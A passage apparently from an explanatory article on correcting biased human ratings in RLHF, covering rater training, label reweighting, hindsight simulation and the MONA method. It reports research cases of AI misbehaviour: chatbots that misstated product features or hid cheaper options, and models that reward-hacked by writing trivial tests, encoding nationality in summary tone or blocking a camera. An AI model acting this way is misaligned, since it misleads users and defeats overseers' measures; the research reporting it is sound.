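So far Bhamidipaty and colleagues have tested the method only with labels from a program with access to the true rules. A simulator learned from scratch required around a million labels to match one learned from 1,000 observed moves. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer labels. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 93.2% when the questions started from random positions, and to 97.2% when they focused on positions where the simulator was least certain.

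Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the labels to correct the simulator, which makes sense for walls because people know that walls are solid. It would not make sense for how long test score gains last, because a rater who overreacts will find it realistic that most of a 12-point gain survives. Developers should use such labels to learn what the rater believes, and use real outcomes to learn what actually happens.

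For example, they could show her two possible results for a student who has just gained 12 points by cramming, such as 4 and 8 points above average next week, and ask which is more realistic. By varying the numbers, they can find pairs where she is equally likely to choose either result. If she considers errors in both directions equally likely, her forecast is halfway between the two. Here her forecast would be 6.24 points, while the past students' scores would average 2.4.

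## Changing the rater, the question or the weight of each label

A belief model corrects the rater's mistake after she makes it. Developers can also try to prevent the mistake by showing her how quickly similar gains faded, asking her a different question or training her to forecast. If they already have the labels, they can discard the suspicious ones or give them less weight.

### Showing raters the relevant numbers

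*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a display can change people's labels. Participants were taught a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Each move subtracts a point or two, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

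There are two sensible ways to compare such clips. People can go by the score so far, which is the partial return, or they can look ahead and ask how much the moves have cost the van compared with the best possible route. The researchers tried to steer people towards each rule in turn, then counted how many labels fitted it:

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Fit without the change | Fit with the change |
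|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown beside the clips | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown beside the clips | Look ahead | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Look ahead | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Look ahead | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
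| Wording of the question | Look ahead | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first two rows come from the largest experiment, with about 40 people in each group. The researchers displayed the relevant number for each clip but didn't tell anyone to use it, and the fit still rose by 20 to 27 percentage points.

Calculating those numbers requires the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. Forecasts are easier in this respect, because developers can use past scores to estimate how long students' gains last without knowing what anybody wants.

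Raters should probably see a summary instead of a long history. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people still overreacted when they saw a chart of 40 past values, but a line at the long-run average removed about 80% of the bias. For the study advice, the summary might be a note that students who gained 12 points by cramming kept an average of 2.4 of those points a week later.

Suppose such a note also removed 80% of the rater's bias. She would then count 8% of the fading gain instead of 40%, and expect about 3.2 points from cramming and 4.9 from daily practice. She would choose daily practice 85% of the time, compared with 28% before and 92% for a correct forecaster. A much weaker note would still lead her to choose daily practice most of the time, because she only needs to count less than about 29% of the fading gain. The 80% assumption is optimistic, since the line helped people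 predict simple series of numbers and nobody seems to have tried it on raters comparing text.

A display can also mislead raters. If most of the past crammers were struggling students who had started late, their gains may have faded faster than other students' would. Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences between clips of legal driving by showing them crashes first, so a badly chosen example could change the labels as easily as a good one. Developers should choose the comparison group before they see which advice it favours.

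### Rewording the question

Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the results are less impressive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues normally asked, "Which path do you prefer?" When they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, more labels matched the score so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already looking ahead. Each group had only nine people after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

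In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places. The researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where the van happened to come out. The only significant change was towards judging the quality of the decisions instead, so even a question that looks harmless needs a pilot test.

The wording that worked asked about something people could see. A rating project could do the same by asking which advice raises this week's score more. The rater would correctly answer cramming, and the developers could then multiply each gain by its known persistence (0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for cramming and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for the other advice). The rater would no longer have to forecast, but the developers would lose anything she knows about the particular student, such as that he always forgets what he crams.

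Designers who want a rater's forecast should name the outcome and the date. Asking "Which advice will lead to the higher score next week?" ensures that every rater forecasts the same thing, though it won't stop them from overreacting. "Which advice is better in the long run?" is riskier, because raters may imagine different outcomes and people tend to overreact more when they predict further ahead.

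### Training raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained people to follow each rule, using worked examples and practice pairs with feedback. Both kinds of training worked when people then labeled clips from the same game. In a new game about a spaceship, only the simple rule carried over. People who had learned the look-ahead rule found it harder to concentrate and thought they were worse at applying their rule. The researchers suspect the training tired them out.

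These results are tentative because each group had only ten people. The trained groups also answered a question that named their rule, so the question may explain part of the effect. In the original game, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the look-ahead group, which makes the two harder to compare. Everyone labelled the clips straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the effect would last.

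Better-fitting labels didn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, training people to use the score so far made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attribute to a weakness of partial returns. In the spaceship game, both kinds of training improved the learned reward, though the look-ahead training hadn't measurably changed how well the labels fitted.

The best-known trials of forecasting training took place in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with no training. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). The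 organisers taught either probabilistic reasoning or a method for thinking through scenarios, according to the online guide *Better forecasting*. This was a rare case of training against biases that improved people's decisions, according to the same guide.

It is less clear that the training reduced bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament data to estimate how much of the improvement in accuracy came from less bias, less noise and better use of information. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post about the paper, lists a small reduction in noise as the effect of training. Another blog, Commoncog, quotes Satopää as saying before publication that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together had all reduced noise, but only teamwork had reduced bias. Some other analyses of the tournaments do find less bias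 after training.

Bias here means consistently giving probabilities that are too high or too low. Someone who overreacts equally to good and bad news may be right on average, so her overreaction could count as noise rather than bias. Some of the fall in noise might therefore be a fall in overreaction, but we can't tell how much from these results.

Even if the whole improvement came from reduced overreaction, it would be too small to change the rater's preference in the study-advice example. With an 11% cut in her squared forecasting error, she would count about 38% of the fading gain instead of 40%, and she would still pick cramming 68% of the time. The training would have to cut her squared error by about half to make her prefer daily practice.

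Training raters to judge persistence, or how long effects last, might do better. Bastianello and Imas improved people's forecasts by directing their attention to it. Raters could practise on past students and see how much of each gain survived. Practice alone probably isn't enough, since participants in the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues saw the result after every forecast and still overreacted. Developers should measure raters' implied persistence before and after the training, on students not used in it, instead of relying on a general accuracy score.

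### Giving suspect labels less weight

Developers who can't collect new labels can change how much the existing ones count. Horter and colleagues do this by giving every label its own β. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. For the larger of their two datasets, they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(30 × (D − 0.4)))

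A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The numbers 30 and 0.4 were chosen by testing different values on separate data.

The study-advice example shows how large the difference in weight has to be. Let d be the learned lead of cramming over daily practice, β_A the value for labels that choose cramming, and β_B the value for labels that choose daily practice. With 72% of labels for cramming and 28% for daily practice, the algorithm minimises

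loss = 0.72 × ln(1 + exp(−β_A d)) + 0.28 × ln(1 + exp(β_B d))

At d = 0, where the two pieces of advice tie, the slope of this curve is (0.28β_B − 0.72β_A)/2. The curve has a single lowest point, and that point lies on the side of daily practice only if the slope at zero is positive. The condition is therefore

β_B / β_A > 0.72 / 0.28 ≈ 2.6

To reverse cramming's learned lead, labels that choose daily practice have to count more than about 2.6 times as much as labels that choose cramming. Lowering β equally for all labels leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 and increases the lead, because the lead, d, equals 0.96/β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises it from 0.96 to 1.92.

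The judge's scores must also fall in the right range. If D is 0.45 for choices of cramming and 0.35 for choices of daily practice, the values of β are 0.18 and 0.82, a ratio of 4.5, and daily practice comes out ahead. If the scores are instead 0.30 and 0.10, the judge rates the cramming choices as three times as likely to be biased, but the values of β are 0.95 and almost 1, so cramming stays ahead.

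Even when reweighting corrects the order, it doesn't recover the right gap. With a β of 0.18 for cramming and 0.82 for daily practice, the system learns that daily practice leads by about 0.95 points instead of 2.4. To get the gap right while keeping β at 1 for daily practice, the developers would have to set it at about 0.06 for cramming, a number they couldn't work out without already knowing the gap. The size of the gap matters if the system has to weigh the higher score against something else, such as extra effort.

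Horter and colleagues tested their method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. The larger one has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and assigned the labels themselves, with the biased answer winning a set share of the comparisons. After training a reward model and then a language model on these labels, they measured how often the language model gave the unbiased answer:

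| Unbiased to biased labels | β = 1 for every label | Lower β for suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1 all gave similarly bad results, as the calculation predicts. The method did worse as the biased majority grew, as expected, because a larger majority requires a larger difference in weight.

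One test used the smaller dataset, which has 205 questions. When the judge scored only how likely a question was to provoke a bias, the model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with ordinary training. When the judge scored the rater's actual choice, the model gave the unbiased answer 54.6% of the time. A score for the question lowers β by the same amount whichever answer the rater chose, so it can't overturn a majority. There were only 21 test questions, but the difference is large.

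The benefit of reweighting depends on how accurately the judge identifies the more biased choice in a pair. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias to find and reverse scores that tended to be backwards, after which the judge was right on 82% of pairs in the larger dataset. Reweighting raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

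The smaller dataset includes the regression fallacy, in which people expect an unusually good or bad result to continue. This is close to overreaction, but the dataset's questions have known answers. A judge of study advice would have to predict that the gain from cramming fades. If developers have a model that predicts this, they could use its forecasts directly instead of guessing at weights. Reweighting is more useful when the judge can recognise a mistake in the rater's choice but can't predict the outcome.

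### Removing inconsistent raters

A cheaper approach is to remove raters who contradict themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks at 100 people who had rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was more than random scatter around the same opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model, and they found no personal characteristics that a project could use to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

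They also point out that consistency checks miss people who interpret a question differently from what the designers intended but do so every time. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass. A filter may even favour the raters who overreact most. This table shows four raters who compare cramming with daily practice twice, assuming β = 1 and independent random errors:

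| Share of the fading gain she counts | Chance of choosing cramming | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct forecast) | 8% | 85% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 40% | 72% | 60% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The rater who thinks every gain is permanent is the most consistent of the four, because the two options look so different to her. A filter that kept only consistent raters would keep her and the correct forecaster, and remove many of those in between. If many raters in a pool greatly overreact and few forecast well, filtering could make the majority's answer worse.

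Comparing raters with one another doesn't correct their overreaction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average of people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, so an error that everyone shares would remain.

Raters may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises from, say, 50% to 53%.

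Shared conditions also make a large pool less informative than it looks. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The labels are about as precise as those from 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no new data from raters. Most of the evidence that such work causes stress comes from content moderation, but the costly-recall theory of overreaction gives a reason to look for a similar effect in forecasts. If recalling older cases takes effort, tired raters may rely even more on the latest impression. A project could test this by giving the same pairs to randomly chosen raters at the start and end of a shift.

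A better filter would test how accurately raters predict outcomes. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the Good Judgment Project, which took part in the forecasting tournaments, identified its most accurate members and gave their forecasts more weight. A rating project could ask all its raters to predict the scores of past students and favour those with the smallest errors. Unlike a consistency check, this would catch a rater who thinks every gain is permanent. It helps less if everyone in the pool overreacts, because even the most accurate raters may still prefer cramming.

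### Whether this imposes the designers' views

One objection is that retraining raters or overruling their choices will produce labels that reflect the developers' opinions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. But when they asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the average answer was 4.2 out of 7 for the rule based on the score so far, compared with 6.3 for the rule based on looking ahead. Many people were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully accept. This does no harm if the algorithm treats the labels as answers to "Which path has the higher score so far?", but it would be wrong to treat them as opinions about which path is better.

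Giving raters facts is easier to defend than giving them a rule, because a rater who learns that most of the gain from cramming fades can still recommend it to a student who only needs to pass on Friday. This information should change the rater's forecasts without changing what she wants. Developers can check this by asking her to choose between stated outcomes, such as a higher score and less work, with and without the information, and seeing whether her choices stay the same.

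Developers still have some influence over raters because they choose which facts to show. If they show only test scores, raters may pay less attention to stress or lost sleep. It would be sensible to ask raters beforehand which consequences matter to them and provide information on those as well.

Reweighting is harder to justify because the rater never finds out that a judge has overruled her. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for their example, a logic puzzle in which most people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. It is less convincing for advice, where a rater who seems to be overreacting may know something that the judge doesn't.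 Developers could send the disputed pairs back to her with the relevant facts and ask her to choose again. If she still picks cramming, they should ask her why before they reduce the weight of her label.

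## Rating outcomes instead of forecasts

A rater who sees students' scores from next week doesn't have to guess how much of this week's gain will last. Developers can wait for the real outcome or use a computer model to simulate a plausible one. A rater gives a foresight rating before she knows the outcome and a hindsight rating after she has seen it. Liang and colleagues built a training method on simulated outcomes called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

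### Why the simulator shouldn't read the sales talk

Foresight ratings reward a system for making raters hopeful, whether or not the hope is justified. Liang and colleagues therefore replace the foresight value, which depends on the rater's beliefs, with a hindsight value from a world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen:

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes the world model predicts

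The world model can be an ordinary language model, as long as developers leave the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot's answer can then affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the user does. If the chatbot claims that most students keep what they gain from cramming, a trusting rater might raise her forecast from 6.24 points to 10. But the claim doesn't change how much the simulated student gains from cramming, so it doesn't improve the outcome the rater sees.

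This works even if the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't make them worse by exaggerating. But the mistakes can still put the advice in the wrong order. If the world model overreacts as much as the rater does, it will still favour cramming, even when the chatbot describes the outcome honestly.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two answers by at most

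γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor. If each step is a week, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after ten weeks and 0.04 after a year. The proof assumes that the rater judges only what she has seen. A real rater may treat the last result as news and extrapolate from it. If the simulation of the study advice stopped this week, she would see gains of 12 and 6 points, which are exactly the numbers that misled her before.

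### Hindsight training in simulated shops

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the user chooses one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot can see the full descriptions, which sometimes leave a feature unspecified, but the user has to ask the chatbot about them.

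The user has one essential requirement and wants to meet it cheaply. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. Choosing an option that meets it scores the price of the cheapest such option divided by the price paid. For example, someone who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The team trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 comparisons for each setting. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the user and the outcome, and chose the better conversation. In the ordinary version it chose straight after the conversation, and in the hindsight version it was first shown whether the purchase met the requirement.

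These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO trains a separate reward model and scores new answers with it, while DPO learns directly from the recorded comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

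Chatbots trained on immediate ratings satisfied nearly every simulated user but led many of them to buy the wrong thing. One told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings said none of the options had it. A third training method, SimPO, gave a similar true benefit with hindsight ratings (0.16), and the restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

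Hindsight ratings can still reward a chatbot for misleading customers. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and scored 0.81. Since the simulated outcome covered only the chosen product, the customer never learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, which is seldom possible outside a simulated shop.

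### What happened with real users

The team then recruited 200 people for a shopping study with ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

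| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the advice helped.

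This is good evidence that hindsight ratings can produce a more useful chatbot. The study tested only ten sets of replies from each chatbot, because the replies were written in advance, but the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios.

The study is weaker evidence about overreaction. The shoppers made mistakes largely because the chatbot told them false things, and believing a false statement is different from reading too much into a true one. Nobody measured whether the shoppers' forecasts moved too far, or whether hindsight corrected that error. The tasks were also short, and each had a requirement that anyone could check after the purchase, whereas it is much harder to tell whether career advice was good.

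A language model, rather than people, provided the training labels. To check them, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority agreed with the model every time. If the majority agreed with the model on only 75% of all such pairs, it would agree on all ten in a sample about one time in 18.

### The cost of waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the advice. Suppose individual students' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting daily practice's 2.4-point lead with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of students needed for each piece of advice is

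n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2.4² ≈ 273

One comparison therefore needs 546 students, whereas Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each chatbot. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many students. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces the number needed to about 139 students per piece of advice if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with next week's scores.

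A reward model can combine weak evidence from many comparisons, so a project doesn't have to settle each one separately. But the evidence from each student is very weak. If one student crams and another practises daily, the one who practises scores higher only 57% of the time. It would take about 67 students on each side for the averages to favour daily practice 92% of the time, which is how often a single rater who forecasts correctly favours it. But more outcomes bring the average closer to the truth, unlike more ratings from someone who overreacts.

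Some users also ignore the advice. In a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). If a quarter of the students ignored both kinds of study advice and gained nothing, the average difference would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.8. The project would then need about 485 students per piece of advice.

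Other students never report back. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later. At that 37% response rate, a project would need to start with about 736 students per piece of advice to end up with 273.

Recruiting more people doesn't help if those who drop out differ from those who stay. Suppose half the crammers gain 10.4 points and the other half lose 5.6, for a true average gain of 2.4. If 60% of the first half report their scores but only 30% of the second half do, the average reported gain is 5.1 points. Cramming then looks better than daily practice, which raises scores by 4.8 points. *Living with AI Companions* used a statistical correction for selective dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. Collecting scores directly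 from the school would be safer.

Letting students choose which advice to follow can also bias the results. Those who cram may already be behind, so a simple comparison would make cramming look worse than it is. The project could avoid this by assigning the advice at random, which is reasonable when both options are sensible but unacceptable when one could do serious harm. Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. A developer who updates a chatbot every few months can't wait five years to learn whether its career advice worked.

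### Real outcomes in recent research

Recent trials show why rating outcomes may be worth the trouble. In the British trial, advice from GPT-4o brought no lasting gain in well-being over casual conversation with it, as measured two to three weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood more in the moment than chatbots designed to avoid one. The advantage shrank with repeated use and didn't lead to better psychological or social health after a month. A rater who expected the early improvement in mood to last would have overrated the relationship-seeking chatbots.

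People can also rate an adviser highly when its advice has no effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. People judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

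These studies measured outcomes but did not train a system on them. The clearest example of such training comes from advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past clicks to train a language model that rewrites advertisements. They paired advertisements that differed only in their text and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as preferred. They then trained a reward model on these pairs in the usual way. Thousands of people had seen each text, so the labels compared averages instead of individual reactions.

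In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who could use the new model had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model that only imitated good advertisements (p = 0.03). *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains a model on real clicks, counting an advertisement as successful if it beats the text a person wrote for the same product.

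Clicks arrive within seconds, so they are convenient but not very informative about later benefits. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers' real goal is usually a purchase, but purchases are so rare that data on them would be much noisier. A click is also partly a forecast, because it depends on what the person expects to find. An exaggerated advertisement can get more clicks and disappoint more buyers. Using real behaviour as the reward therefore doesn't remove overreaction if the behaviour comes before the consequences.

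When outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, developers can train a model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. They need to update that model with fresh outcomes from time to time. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed predictor of results gave good feedback early in training but became less reliable as the system it was scoring changed. The way the predictor is trained also affects its accuracy. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a fairly accurate world model and trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred, while training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points.

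### Judging the advice by luck

Knowing the outcome can also mislead raters. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on chance. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same risk in both cases.

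That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, against 0.96 after a failure). Telling raters to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to be enough.

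Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence when the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A rater who has no other information about cramming can learn something about it from a student's poor score. The bias appears when she already knows the odds and changes her mind about the advice because one student got lucky.

Luck does less harm in reward learning than in a courtroom, because the developers want to know what happens on average. If raters score each result in proportion to its real benefit, good and bad luck cancel out over many students. Luck does more harm when raters compare results. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 compares the score of one student who practised daily with the score of one who crammed. She prefers the daily practice about 57% of the time, because chance decides most of the comparisons. A reward model that fits a single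 reward to each piece of advice will learn a gap of 0.27 points instead of 2.4. The order is right, but the gap is about a ninth of what it should be, so a minor drawback could outweigh it.

Rare disasters can make the reward model rank the worse advice higher. Suppose staying up all night raises nine students' scores by 5 points each, while a tenth student sleeps through the test and loses 60, for an average loss of 1.5 points. Going to bed early gains every student 2 points. A rater who compares one result of each kind will choose the all-night session about 86% of the time, and the reward model will score that session 1.8 points above going to bed early, when it should be 3.5 points below. Developers can avoid both problems by averaging the outcomes before anyone compares them, or by attaching the reward to test points instead of to the advice.

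### Judging the advice by what might have been

Raters also compare the outcome with what else could have happened. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Although he got $200 either way, people rated his choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

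A rater's own earlier forecast could be a similar point of comparison, although this experiment didn't test that. The rater in the study-advice example overrates cramming by 3.84 points and daily practice by 0.48, so she is disappointed by those amounts when she sees the real gains, which are 2.4 for cramming and 4.8 for daily practice. If she takes off half a point for every point of disappointment, her hindsight ratings are 0.48 and 4.56. She now correctly rates daily practice above cramming, but by 4.08 points when the real difference is 2.4.

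A system could exploit this by promising too little. If it recommends daily practice and persuades her to expect no gain, the 4.8-point gain pleasantly surprises her and she rates it 7.2. RLHS is also vulnerable, because its raters see the conversation as well as the outcome. A simple precaution is to have a different person rate the outcome without reading what the chatbot promised.

AI assistance might also help raters. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults on several biases, including outcome bias. It found that AI advice could reduce biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the AI gave its advice.

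Judging people by results may also change the demonstrations they provide. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggest this is because people expect others to judge them by the outcome. If a project pays human tutors by results, they might therefore do their best work with students who are already likely to succeed.

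### The case for approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) object to outcome ratings for a different reason. In *MONA*, they worry that a system rewarded for distant outcomes will find ways to reach them that people don't understand or wouldn't approve of. A tutoring system rewarded for average test scores might raise the average by persuading the weakest students to stay home on test day, with messages that could each look like kind advice.

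They call this multi-step reward hacking. Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step only on the reward for that step:

ordinary training: reward for a step = its immediate reward + all later rewards

MONA: reward for a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, acting as the rater, bases her approval of a step on how useful she expects it to be later, before she sees any consequences. The system can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to her. It gains nothing now from setting up an easy reward for later.

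In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both versions received the same feedback, so the improvement came from how MONA used it in training.

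In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept them. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

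Farquhar and colleagues draw their main evidence against simulated outcomes from the same task. They replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, even though it was still optimising only one step at a time. They cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback and name RLHS as an example of the approach. They would rather keep foresight ratings and find other ways to deal with flattery, which takes only one step.

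The danger shown in the experiment is real, but it depends on a faulty measure of success. The loan data rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers didn't want. In the simulated shops, the measure was whether the customer got a suitable product at a good price, and the chatbot is meant to steer customers towards that result. Outcome ratings become dangerous when the measure leaves out something people care about and the system has several steps in which to exploit the omission. A chatbot that gives one piece of study advice has little opportunity to do this when a school sets the test, but a tutor that can influence who takes the test has much more.

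### What advance approval asks of the rater

MONA makes the rater's forecast more important, because the system learns about the future only through her approval. If she overreacts and gives cramming more approval than daily practice, the system will learn to recommend cramming. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix a mistake that takes only one step.

They do report that inaccurate foresight can work. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Even when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval, they could find a planning horizon that let the agent do the task well without cheating, although it sometimes had to be longer than one step. But this test covers only random errors, so it doesn't show how much overreaction the method can tolerate.

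Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval from the safest to the least safe. This table applies their ranking to a tutoring system:

| Source of approval | Question for the tutoring system |
|---|---|
| The rater predicts how she would finish the task | Would this step help if I took over the tutoring? |
| The rater predicts the value of the step | Will this step help if the system carries on? |
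| A better forecaster predicts it | What does a research team or a prediction market expect? |
| A simulation in which the rater finishes the task | How does the student score when I carry on? |
| A simulation in which the system finishes the task | How does the student score when the system carries on? |
| The real outcome | How did the student score? |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases. For a rater who overreacts, the third option looks more promising, because a careful forecaster can use past students' results without waiting for the current student's. Those past students should be ones the system didn't teach, so that it can't influence the figures. A better forecaster also adds a risk, since a prediction market might correctly predict that a trick will earn a high reward and approve it for that reason.

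Advance approval can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' tricks. They designed it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

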